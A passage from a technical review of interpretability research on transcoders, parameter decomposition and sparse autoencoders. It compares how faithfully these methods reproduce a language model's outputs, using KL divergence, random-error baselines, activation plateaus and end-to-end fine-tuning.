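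A model with L layers allows 2^L mixtures of original and replacement layers, or about 268 million for the 28 layers of the smaller model that Hu and colleagues studied. The bridging losses cover only mixtures with a single switch from one model to the other. To save compute, each training step used one randomly chosen switching point. Even so, adding the output and bridging losses roughly tripled the compute needed for training.

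The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differed from that of the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Different top prediction |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| With adapters, 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% |
| With adapters, 10 active features per token | 9.2% |
| With fine-tuned MLPs instead of adapters | 8.5% |

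These results aren't comparable with the 50% match in *Circuit Tracing*. The adapters only have to supply the difference between two similar MLPs, and the test text was not restricted to uncertain predictions.

Hu and colleagues also replaced only the first k layers, only the final k layers, or a single layer. The KL divergence fell steadily as they used fewer adapter layers, which suggests that later adapters were not correcting errors from earlier ones. However, the bridging losses directly minimize the divergences for the first k and final k layers, so replacing a single middle layer is a more independent test. The divergence in that test was also lower than with every layer replaced.

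The strongest evidence for the bridging losses is that without them, the KL divergence rose in the partial replacements, especially when adapters replaced the final layers, even though the squared error of the hidden states stayed very low. So adapters can match the activations at every layer and still work poorly on the original model's own activations. The bridging losses would not detect a memorized feature like the one in Olah's example, though, because that feature gives the right output on the training text.

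### Taking the weights apart

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, don't use a stand-in at all. A transcoder has a different form from the MLP it replaces and can compute things that the MLP could not. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), instead splits each of the model's own weight matrices into simple parts:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

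Each part reads the activation along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A second network estimates how important each part is for each token, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. Training favors few important parts and requires the predictions to survive the removal of the others. In each test, the model runs with altered weights

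W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ m_Δ ≤ 1

and the loss is the KL divergence from the original predictions. A part with importance 1 always stays in full. A part with importance 0 may be kept, removed or scaled down.

Ideally, the predictions would stay the same under every permitted combination of removals. Removing all the unimportant parts together is not a sufficient test, because their effects might cancel. Suppose one part raises the logit for "Paris" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 5, so VPD would count both as important.

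Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example. For each training text, we could invent a separate set of weights that gives the right output and call it the only important part for that text. This would reproduce every prediction with one active part, but it would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the model. Restoring some of the parts invented for other texts would generally make the output wrong, so requiring the output to stay right whichever parts are restored rules out the lookup table. This requirement also lets us combine explanations of two texts, because the parts needed for one don't interfere with the other.

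Testing every combination is infeasible, so training uses random removals and adversarial ones, which are found by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible. The adversarial removals are a much harder test. Suppose there are 10,000 unimportant parts, half of which raise a logit by 0.001 when removed and half of which lower it by 0.001. Scaling each part by a random amount typically changes the logit by about 0.03, but removing only the first half raises it by 5.

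The model in the study had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD split 24 of its matrices into parts, about 10,000 of which were ever used. On average, 205 of these were important for a given token. The model's cross-entropy rose from 2.71 to 2.84 with random removals and to 2.94 with every unimportant part removed. The original model had reached 2.94 after 11.8% of its training compute.

The decomposition did much worse against an adversary that used many steps of gradient ascent. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness but argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because an adversary can add up tiny effects that would almost never matter otherwise, as in the example with 10,000 parts. They haven't settled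 how much robustness is enough.

### Three ways to run the same replacement

Bushnaq and colleagues first compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained on squared error, replacing all four MLPs at once. VPD raised the cross-entropy less at equal sparsity, whether they counted active parts per module, active parts per MLP output or total active parameters. Because only VPD had been trained on the model's output, they repeated the comparison with transcoders trained on KL divergence.

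They trained and tested these transcoders in three ways. The first replaces all four MLPs and has each transcoder read the altered residual stream, so errors are passed on. The second also replaces all four, but gives each transcoder the clean input its MLP would have received in the original model. The third replaces one MLP at a time and averages the results. A transcoder that exactly reproduced its MLP would do equally well in all three, since it would introduce no errors.

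The table gives the increase in cross-entropy for per-layer transcoders with 8 to 32 active features, and for VPD with all parts of nonzero importance kept. A dash marks a result that the paper plots without stating a number.

| Method | Tested with errors passed on | Tested with clean inputs | Tested one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 | — |
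| Transcoders trained with clean inputs | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best | — |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.56–0.99 | — | 0.13–0.19 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders trained on clean inputs had the lowest increase in loss with all four layers replaced, but failed badly when errors were passed on. An increase of 2.9 to 3.5 reduces the typical probability of the correct token to 3% to 6% of its original value. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Overall, a mismatch between training and testing made the increase 3 to 20 times as large.

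The transcoders trained with errors passed on are the most informative case, because they did much worse on clean inputs, which ought to have made their task easier. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that each transcoder had learned both to imitate its own MLP and to correct the specific errors of the transcoders before it. Without those errors, the corrections make the output worse. Testing the output only under the training conditions would not have revealed this.

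VPD did not have the lowest error under matched conditions. With clean inputs, for example, transcoders with 16 active features raised the cross-entropy by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this higher error as the expected drawback of not learning to compensate.

### How much the comparison supports

The test is strong evidence that training several transcoders jointly on the output can produce compensating errors. It is weaker evidence that VPD is faithful, because VPD's training already includes many random and adversarial combinations of removals, some of which resemble the test conditions, while the transcoders were each trained under only one condition. The three-way comparison also did not include transcoders trained on squared error, the kind used in *Circuit Tracing*, or transcoders trained with bridging losses or later-layer terms, which penalize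 compensation.

VPD's equal scores are also a little puzzling. An imperfect but faithful reconstruction should do less damage when it replaces one MLP than when it replaces four, as happened with the transcoders trained one layer at a time. The paper attributes VPD's stability to its varied training and to keeping the original architecture, but neither obviously explains why replacing one layer does as much damage as replacing four. The increase of 0.23 for removing unimportant parts from all 24 matrices is also smaller than the 0.32 to 0.42 reported here for the MLPs alone, so the two evaluations presumably differ in some other way. The comparison between clean inputs and inputs that carry errors from earlier layers is easier to interpret, because both conditions replace the same four layers.

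The people who designed the test also built the method that did best on it, and nobody knows whether the result would hold in a model with dozens of layers, where errors would pass through more layers. Braun also led the earlier work on end-to-end dictionaries, so at least one critic of output training helped develop it. Scaling VPD takes a lot of compute because each adversarial test requires several passes through the model to find damaging removals, and a separate network has to estimate the importance of every part at every token.

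Other measurements in the paper are mixed. VPD's loss doesn't include hidden activations, yet their squared error was 0.41, compared with 0.33 when training minimized it directly. This suggests that VPD mostly follows the original's intermediate states. But VPD was less consistent across random seeds than per-layer transcoders trained on squared error. The average cosine similarity between a direction and its closest match in another run was 0.48 for the directions that VPD parts write to, 0.44 for per-layer transcoders trained on the output, and 0.81 for those trained on squared error. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition, so they give this result limited weight.

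The low similarity also makes it harder to interpret the evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting. That evidence is the share of parts in a small decomposition that had more than one match in a decomposition eight times as large, where a match is a cosine similarity above 0.5. The share was 57.0% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But if the typical VPD part has a best match with a similarity of only 0.48 even between runs of the same size, few parts can have two matches above 0.5, whether or not they split.

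A faithful account of the weights should also let researchers change a model's behavior predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one part that is active at the start of emoticons so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of added weights on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects on nearby tokens but more on the rest of the text. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this behavior because few parts seemed to be involved in it, and they describe the experiment as very preliminary.

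## Do dictionary errors do more damage than random errors of the same size?

Activation error treats all errors of the same length as equally bad. We can test this by comparing a dictionary's error with a random error of equal length. If both change the model's predictions by the same amount, length is a fair proxy for damage. In an early test on GPT-2 small, the dictionary's errors did several times as much damage, but much of the difference depended on the kind of random error used for comparison.

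### Reconstructions and random points at the same distance

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested a public set of SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Each had 32 × 768 = 24,576 directions. The test covered 2 million tokens, in 16,000 texts of 128 tokens. Gurnee replaced each activation x either with its reconstruction x̂ or with a random point at the same distance from x:

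x + ‖x̂ − x‖ r

where r is a random vector of length one. This random error is isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely.

At every layer, the reconstructions changed the predictions more than the random points did. The average KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, and the cross-entropy increase was two to four times as large. Other replacements helped to rule out simple explanations:

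| Replacement for x | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction x̂ | High |
| x̂, rescaled to the length of x | Slightly higher |
| Random point at the same distance from x | Much lower |
| Random vector at the same angle to x | Much lower |
| x, rescaled to the length of x̂ | Almost zero |

Reconstructions from this kind of SAE are usually too short, but the bottom row shows that almost all the damage comes from the change in direction rather than the change in length.

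To check whether the gap came from similar errors adding up across tokens, Gurnee replaced the activation at position 32 only. The reconstruction still caused more than twice the KL divergence of a random point at that token and, except for layer 11, at the next one. Accumulation across tokens therefore can't be the main cause of the gap.

The effect varied widely between tokens. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random points at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many others did far more. Rare words don't explain the bad cases, since the gap between reconstruction damage and random damage had about zero correlation with token frequency. But tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too. Engels and colleagues later found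 a similar pattern in activation error, where larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same contexts as smaller ones.

The gap was much smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, where reconstructions caused 0.9 to 1.7 times the KL divergence of random points. At some layers, then, the random error was slightly worse. Gurnee expected a smaller gap because replacing one sublayer's output changes less than replacing the whole residual stream. That explains why both KL divergences are lower, but it doesn't explain the lower ratio if KL divergence grows with the square of the error's length, because the length then cancels out. A reader repeated the comparison on the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, matching angles instead of distances, and found that random errors in GPT-2's first attention output were very damaging. The result for the residual stream therefore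 doesn't hold for every part of a model.

Gurnee's test shows that two errors of equal length can differ in their effect on the output by a factor of two to four on average. Activation error may still be a reasonable way to choose between dictionaries. If every SAE's errors are about three times as harmful as isotropic ones, ranking SAEs by MSE gives the right order.

### Activation plateaus

Random errors may do little damage because the model is robust to them. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) perturbed activations near the start of GPT-2 small and measured the change in its predictions by KL divergence. They used ten-token texts and perturbed only the last position. When they rotated a real activation toward a random direction while keeping its length fixed, the KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. They call this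 flat region an activation plateau.

Rotating an activation by 40° moves it by 2 sin 20° ≈ 0.68 of its length. A reconstruction whose squared error is 20% of the activation's squared length differs from it by √0.2 ≈ 0.45 of that length, so a random error of that size would be well inside the plateau.

KL divergence is always flat for very small errors, so a comparison with artificial starting points gives better evidence for plateaus. Heimersheim and Mendel applied the same perturbations to vectors drawn from a normal distribution and found no plateau. In *Characterizing stable regions*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that these plateau regions appear to be much larger than the regions where a network's MLPs are exactly linear.

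Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the mechanism in GPT-2 Large. They took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token and moved gradually from one text's activation to the other's. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first text's output, changed abruptly partway, and then stayed close to the second's. Each further layer made these plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The MLPs' Jacobians were much larger at the boundary than on either side. A sensitivity measured at x can therefore badly underestimate the effect of an error large enough to cross a boundary.

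One theory of plateaus is that later layers have to suppress the interference that superposition causes between features. Suppose they filter out any reading below 1. A random error of length 10 in 768 dimensions changes the reading along a given direction by about 10/√768 ≈ 0.36, which is below the threshold. An error of the same length along a single feature changes that feature's reading by 10.

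One reader replied to Gurnee's post, using this theory to argue that the gap is evidence for SAEs. If a dictionary has learned the model's real features but gets their strengths slightly wrong, its errors lie along those features, so the model doesn't suppress them. Gurnee found the argument reasonable but too simple. It implies that nearly every reconstruction should do more damage than almost all random points, but many did an ordinary amount.

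Plateaus don't prove the theory either. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's work pointed out that a network without superposition could also have plateaus, as long as it represents features as directions and gives sensible outputs.

### A random error that resembles real activations

Isotropic errors have a more basic weakness as a baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an isotropic error puts much of its length into directions the model hardly uses. Gurnee gave this as one possible explanation, using the example of a 1,000-dimensional space in which activations occupy only 500 dimensions and the model ignores the rest. A random error then has half of its squared length in the ignored dimensions. An SAE error of the same size that stays within the 500 used dimensions would cause twice the KL divergence, even if nothing were wrong with the SAE.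 In 768 dimensions, the same reasoning gives a ratio of 4.5 if the model uses about 171 of them equally.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) therefore built random errors with the same covariance as real activations. They drew two vectors, a₁ and a₂, from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the activations at the chosen layer. They then rescaled the difference a₁ − a₂ to the length of the SAE error and added it to x.

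Using the difference between two unrelated vectors avoids a problem in the earlier experiments of Heimersheim and Mendel, who had moved x toward another activation x′. Moving a fraction t of the way gives

x + t(x′ − x) = (1 − t)x + tx′

With t = 0.3, every feature in the original activation loses 30% of its strength, which does more damage than adding something unrelated. Heimersheim and Mendel had reported that GPT-2 was more sensitive to moves toward real activations than toward random ones with matching covariance. When Lee and Heimersheim removed the original activation from both directions, the difference almost disappeared, and Heimersheim became less confident in the earlier result.

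They then repeated Gurnee's comparison on about 2 million tokens. Isotropic errors again did much less damage than the reconstructions. But errors with realistic covariance and differences between two real activations both caused KL divergences that were generally closer to those of the reconstructions. At layer 6, the KL divergences nearly matched for SAEs with a range of L0 values. The match was worse at some other layers, and nobody has explained why.

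The sensitivity matrix G from the earlier quadratic formula shows what changed. For small errors of a given length, an isotropic error has an average effect proportional to

tr(G)/d

which weights all d dimensions equally. With the new baseline, the effect is approximately proportional to

tr(GC)/tr(C)

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. This weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Most of Gurnee's gap therefore reflects the fact that GPT-2 is more sensitive to the directions in which its activations vary. Any method that reconstructs activations with vectors resembling them would probably make errors in such directions.

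This partly supports using activation error to estimate damage. At a layer where SAE errors do about as much damage as activation-like errors of equal length, the length of an SAE error predicts its average damage fairly well.

It is less of a defense of the dictionaries, because their errors lie along directions that the model uses. An error affects the model's output about as much as a typical difference between activations of the same length. If a dictionary captured the most important directions first, its errors should have a smaller effect than that. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* gives direct evidence from Google's Gemma-2 2B that these errors contain information. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Transferring the residual-stream errors from a contrasting sentence pushed the model toward the other verb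 form, which an unrelated error would have no particular tendency to do.

Matching the covariance may also be insufficient. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved early-layer activations toward either real activations or random ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. The final layer changed most sharply after an average distance of 20.6 for real targets and 26.2 for random ones. Subtracting the original activation doesn't obviously explain this difference on its own, because both kinds of move do so and the targets were at similar distances. The experiment may have found a larger effect than Lee and Heimersheim's comparison because it used a different layer and a different output measure.

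Giglemiani and colleagues also built artificial activations from SAE directions. These had weaker plateaus than real activations, even when the directions had realistic activation frequencies and angles to one another. Reconstruction error explained little of the difference. A sum of dictionary directions with plausible strengths evidently lacks some structure that real activations have. Engels and colleagues similarly found that sums of random vectors reproduced the behavior of activations less well than sums of SAE directions did.

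### How strongly the model responds to single directions

If SAE directions are the model's own features, moving an activation along one should have a large effect. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Lindsey tested this in a four-layer transformer by setting a feature's strength to zero or doubling it wherever the feature was active, then comparing the increase in loss with that from other changes of the same length. The model responded to feature directions more than chance would suggest, although Lindsey noted that isotropic directions are probably a weak baseline for this test too.

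Removing a feature did much more damage than doubling it, although both move the activation by the same distance in opposite directions. The quadratic formula for KL divergence can't produce this difference, because eᵀGe is the same for e and −e, but Lindsey measured the loss, which can also change in proportion to the error itself. A dictionary that misses a feature in effect removes it. The difference between two unrelated activations doesn't remove features in this way, so as a baseline error it may still do too little damage for a fair comparison with an SAE that mainly omits features.

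Lee and Heimersheim instead added SAE directions that were inactive in the text. On average, all of them had more effect than isotropic directions. Compared with the activation-like baseline, the result depended on the dictionary, and some SAE directions had less effect than a random mixture. Directions from SAEs with a lower L0 had more effect.

They also compared local and end-to-end dictionaries from Braun and colleagues, with L0 values of about 30. The plain end-to-end directions had the least effect, even though training selects them for their influence on the output. At short distances, local directions also had more effect than directions trained with later-layer terms, but the difference shrank at longer distances.

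Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end directions are spread more evenly over the space. The freedom described in the discussion of random seeds could cause this. If a dictionary learns u + w in place of u, where w has the same length but no effect on the later layers, a small step along u + w causes half the KL divergence of an equal step along u. The dictionary can make up for this by using the direction with a larger strength in the reconstruction, so sensitivity per unit of length is a poor measure of a direction's importance. Lee and Heimersheim also note that matching L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end dictionaries preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0.

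A direction chosen for its meaning can also have less effect than a random one. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) tested whether SAE features can suppress personal information such as names. At layer 20 of a Gemma model, a random direction changed the log probability more than the selected feature did in all 50 test pairs. The random intervention had the same strength at each token and the same consistency of direction across the text, so its size doesn't explain the result. Other directions from the same SAE also matched or beat the selected one. Only one of the 36 combinations of model, layer and type of information gave a strong and clean effect.

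### What happens beyond an end-to-end reconstruction

Splicing measures the output only at x̂. Lee and Heimersheim also moved layer 6 activations along the line from x toward x̂ and past it, up to a distance of 101. The average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82.

For local SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low at first and then rose steadily, much as it did for activation-like random errors. For end-to-end dictionaries, with or without later-layer terms, it stayed low for longer and then rose sharply from a distance of about 50.

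We would expect the low part from training on the output, which keeps the KL divergence low at x̂. This training does not constrain points beyond x̂, and the sharp rise shows that a somewhat longer error in the same direction can be very harmful.

The shrinkage that Braun and colleagues found may contribute to the shape of the curve. If x̂ were exactly 0.31x, moving from x in the direction of the error would reach the zero vector at 1/0.69 ≈ 1.45 times the error's length. Much of the shortening before that point would have little immediate effect, but past zero the activation would point the opposite way and the output would change abruptly. Real end-to-end errors also change the direction of x, so shrinkage can explain only part of the curve's shape.

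### Evidence from larger models

Gurnee's comparison and its revision by Lee and Heimersheim both used GPT-2 small. The closest evidence from larger models concerns chosen directions instead of SAE errors. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a model is more sensitive to single features than to mixtures of them. They studied six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

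They rotated an activation at an early layer toward one direction until the response near the end of the model crossed a threshold, and then did the same for another direction and for mixtures of the two. After scaling each direction by its own sensitivity, they fitted

s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ = 1

where s₁ and s₂ are the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just reaches the threshold. If p = 2, only the combined length matters, as in the quadratic formula. If p is greater than 2, a mixture has to be longer than a single direction to have the same effect.

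On Gemma-2-9B, the average exponent was 2.42 for directions that separate two concepts, such as male and female, and 2.28 (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 2.47) for the 33 most active directions of a Gemma Scope SAE. It was 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for averaged differences between randomly paired activations, which have the covariance of real activations but no common concept. The result for concept directions held in all six models, but the SAE test used only one layer of Gemma-2-9B.

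SAE directions thus have a property that realistic covariance doesn't explain. The effect is modest, though. An equal mixture of n equally sensitive, perpendicular directions has to be longer than a single one by a factor of

n^(1/2 − 1/p)

With p = 2.28, this ratio is 1.04 for two directions and 1.33 for 100, if the fitted formula still holds for that many. Under the quadratic formula, Gurnee's KL ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 correspond to length ratios of 1.5 to 2.1. An SAE error is also a mixture of many features, so its concentration along feature directions probably explains only a small part of that gap. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the exponent for a model's true features may be higher, because in a toy model p fell toward 2 as they turned the directions away from the known features.

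These results support the idea that models suppress errors spread over many features more than errors concentrated on a few. They don't show whether SAE errors in a large model do more damage than activation-like errors of the same length.

### An experiment that could decide the question

A direct test would splice four kinds of error into the same model at the same tokens, all with the length of the SAE's own error:

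- the SAE's error on that token
- the SAE's error on an unrelated token, rescaled
- the difference between two random vectors with the covariance of real activations
- the error that results from slightly changing the strengths of the active SAE directions in an otherwise exact reconstruction, without changing L0

The reader who replied to Gurnee proposed a version of the last comparison. If SAE directions are close to the model's features, changing their strengths should do more damage than a random error. The test would add the change in the SAE's output directly to x, so that the rest of x stays exact.

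Testing the error from an unrelated token would separate two explanations that the existing experiments combine. This error has the typical directions of a dictionary error but no connection to the current text. If it does more damage than the activation-like error, dictionary errors generally tend to lie in directions that strongly affect the model's output. If the token's own error does more damage still, the dictionary is leaving out information that the model uses in that context.

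Both effects could be present at layer 6 and roughly cancel, which would produce the near match. For example, errors from unrelated tokens might do 30% less damage than activation-like errors because the SAE reconstructs the generally important directions well. If each token's own error did 1.43 times as much damage as an error from an unrelated token, it would do about as much damage as an activation-like error (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1).

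Researchers would need to run this test at several layers and error lengths, on models larger than GPT-2, and with changes at one token as well as at all of them. If the token's own error, the unrelated token's error and the activation-like error did similar damage, a single scaling factor per layer could convert squared activation error into an estimate of average KL divergence for small errors. If each token's own error did much more damage than the other two, even an activation error with a fixed weight for each direction would miss part of the damage, because the important directions would change with the text.

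## Is the output error an easily corrected fault or a sign of the wrong features?

An SAE trained on squared error still has some output error, and there are two plausible reasons. The SAE may have learned good features but with slightly wrong decoder vectors, which changes how later layers respond to them. In that case, a small adjustment at the end of training should remove much of the output error. Or the SAE may have used its capacity on features that barely affect the model's output and left out some that matter more. It would then have to learn different features, and training on the output from the start should work much better than a late adjustment.

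### A short fine-tune on the output

In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen, who also led the work on SAEBench, trained SAEs on squared error for 475 million tokens and then on both squared error and KL divergence for another 25 million. The combined loss is

L = ½(MSE + α KL), with α = MSE/KL

The training code recomputes α for every batch. It has to treat α as a constant when it takes the gradient, because otherwise α × KL would simply equal the MSE and the KL divergence would drop out. The gradient is then

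½ MSE × ∇(ln MSE + ln KL)

so a 1% reduction in KL divergence counts as much as a 1% reduction in MSE. The value of the loss always equals the MSE, which means that sparsity penalties tuned for ordinary training still have about the right weight. A fixed α would need tuning for each case, since the ratio of MSE to KL divergence ranged from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and the scaling of the activations.

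Karvonen tested this on Gemma-2-2B, using 65,000 directions with 20, 40, 80 or 160 active at a time (k), and on the smaller Pythia-160M with k = 80. Fine-tuning reduced the cross-entropy increase from splicing by 20% to 50%. The comparison SAEs trained on the combined loss for all 500 million tokens, which took about twice as long. On Gemma, the short fine-tune did at least as well as this full end-to-end training when k was 40, 80 or 160. At k = 160, even training on squared error alone matched it.

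The exception was k = 20, where the fine-tuned SAE did worse. This setting has the least room for features, so the capacity argument of Braun and colleagues predicts the largest advantage for output training here. But the fine-tuned SAE was still improving when training stopped, so a longer fine-tune might have closed the gap.

The comparison is also a limited test of that argument because the loss for Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs included the squared error at the splice throughout training. This term penalized the SAEs for failing to reconstruct even the parts of the activation that the model doesn't use. Neither of Braun and colleagues' end-to-end losses includes it.

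Keeping the squared error in the loss seems to have no downside. When Karvonen fine-tuned one SAE on KL divergence alone, the validation loss was almost the same as with the combined loss, but the MSE was much worse. The MSE was also much worse for the plain end-to-end dictionaries of Braun and colleagues.

### Corrections that leave the active features alone

Even smaller corrections achieved much of the gain. Karvonen tried several on a single TopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 directions and k = 80. One was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains only the product of two thin matrices that is added to it:

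W + AB

The rank is the number of columns in A. A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's weights gave more than half the improvement from full fine-tuning. For a 65,536 by 2,304 matrix, such an adapter has about 136,000 adjustable numbers instead of 151 million.

Karvonen also put a low-rank linear map after the SAE, so that the model received x̂ + UVx̂ instead of x̂. This gave about 60% of the improvement, as did a small two-layer network in the same position. Adding either one to an already fine-tuned SAE helped very little. Karvonen takes this as a sign that all the methods remove the same, easily corrected error.

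The linear map is the most informative of these corrections because it can't change which features are active. Substituting the decoder's formula for x̂ gives

x̂ + UVx̂ = (I + UV)W_dec z + (I + UV)b_dec

This is an ordinary decoder with slightly different columns. It leaves the strengths z unchanged, so more than half of the gain is available from the same features. Consistent with this, the decoder changed more than the encoder during full fine-tuning in three of the four SAEs that Karvonen examined.

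In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned only the decoder of an unusual SAE that picks, for each token, the layer with the most influence on the prediction. This cut the KL divergence by 80%, but the cross-entropy went from 0.20 nats below the original model's to 0.07 nats above it. Before fine-tuning, the reconstructions had made the model predict the text better than it normally does, and KL divergence rises with any change from the original predictions, even an improvement.

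It is tempting to conclude that squared-error training finds the right features and merely gives the wrong weight to some directions. But the weighting of directions can't explain these gains by itself. For fixed strengths z, the decoder with the lowest squared error satisfies

E[ezᵀ] = 0

meaning that its errors are uncorrelated with the strengths. (The bias counts here as a strength that is always 1.) If the sensitivity matrix G were the same for every token, the decoder with the lowest average eᵀGe would have to satisfy G E[ezᵀ] = 0, and the squared-error decoder already does. No change to the decoder could then lower the KL divergence, as far as the quadratic formula holds. The gain has to come from something this calculation leaves out, such as sensitivities that differ between tokens, errors that add up across positions, errors too large for the formula, or a decoder that training had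 not fitted perfectly.

Differences in sensitivity between tokens are enough to make a correction work even when a feature is missing. Suppose a dictionary has no direction for a feature m, and that m is present with strength 1 on 70% of the tokens where some learned feature is active. Squared-error training gives the learned feature's decoder vector a component of 0.7 along m, the average. Now suppose the predictions are four times as sensitive to errors along m when m is present. Raising the component to 0.9 has these effects:

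| | Component 0.7 | Component 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error where m is present (70% of tokens) | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Squared error where m is absent (30% of tokens) | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Average squared error | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Average weighted by sensitivity | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The expected KL divergence falls by about a third, a typical gain from fine-tuning. But the dictionary still lacks m, and its reconstructions have become worse on 30% of the tokens. An easy correction can therefore reduce the output error whether the cause is a simple fault or the wrong features.

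### Adapting the model to the dictionary

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted the language model instead of the SAE. They froze the SAE and trained low-rank adapters on the model's attention and MLP weights so that its predictions with the SAE spliced in would match the original model's. With Gemma Scope SAEs and 15 million training tokens, this closed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy gap, leaving 0.01 to 0.17 nats. The improvement was largest for the largest model, Gemma-2-27B.

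These experiments adapted only the layers after the SAE, because changing earlier layers could have changed the number of active directions. Adapters on just the first of these layers gave 88% of the improvement that adapters on all of them gave.

The adapted layers receive only the reconstructions, so they can't use information that the dictionary dropped at every position. The part of the gap that they closed must come from later layers incorrectly processing what the reconstructions still contain, including indirect evidence of a missing feature from other features that tend to occur with it. The improvement was uneven, as in the example with m, and the loss rose on 37% of tokens.

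Adapting the model also means that the dictionary may no longer explain the original model. Let f be the original later layers and f′ the adapted ones. Training makes f′(x̂) close to f(x), which corrects the predictions but changes the layers that produce them. For example, if the SAE reconstructs a feature at half its proper strength, the next layer can learn to respond to it twice as strongly. A circuit traced through the adapted model would then misstate how strongly the original layers respond to that feature. Fine-tuning the SAE avoids this problem because it leaves the original layers unchanged.

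Some evidence suggests that the adapters mostly correct errors instead of giving the model a new way to compute the answer. Chen and colleagues found that adaptation brought the activations after the splice slightly closer to those of the original model. Still, the adapted model is measurably different. Without any SAE, the adapted Gemma-2-9B scored 68.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 70.0% for the original. The adapted Gemma-2-2B scored slightly higher than its original.

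For TopK SAEs, which have a fixed number of active directions, Chen and colleagues also adapted the layers before the splice. This changes the activation x. The model can learn to move information into directions that the dictionary already has, in which case a low output error partly reflects the model's adaptation to the dictionary. They acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some uses. It would matter less if someone deployed the adapted model with its SAE in place, because the explanation would then describe the system in use.

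Adapting the language model doesn't seem to work better than fine-tuning the SAE. In Karvonen's comparison, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting all of the model's layers, and much better than adapting only the layers after the splice.

### Tests of feature quality

Tests that don't depend on the output error might reveal whether fine-tuning or end-to-end training made the features better or worse. SAEBench is a collection of such tests. The table describes the main ones and gives, where available, the smallest difference between two single scores that is unlikely to be noise. These thresholds come from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, in which Chanin repeated each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE.

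| Test | What it measures | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few directions identify a concept, such as a profession | 0.035 (one direction) |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model's description of a direction predicts where it activates | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | Whether changing some directions alters one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, but not others, such as its language | 0.004 (disentanglement score) |
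| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing directions makes a biased classifier less biased | 0.031 (10 directions removed) |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the directions for one class harms the probe for that class more than other probes | 0.083 (50 directions removed) |
| Feature absorption | Whether other directions take over part of a concept from its main direction | — |
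| Unlearning | Whether suppressing directions removes knowledge of one subject and spares the rest | — |

Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs from the SAEBench collection for 15 million tokens. ReLU SAEs improved substantially at sparse probing and RAVEL but became worse at SCR. TopK SAEs changed less, improving at SCR and TPP but declining at RAVEL and unlearning. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more to gain because their sparsity penalty biases all strengths toward zero.

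Full end-to-end training had a clearer drawback. SAEs trained on the combined loss throughout training scored notably lower on RAVEL, feature absorption, TPP and SCR than SAEs with a similar cross-entropy.

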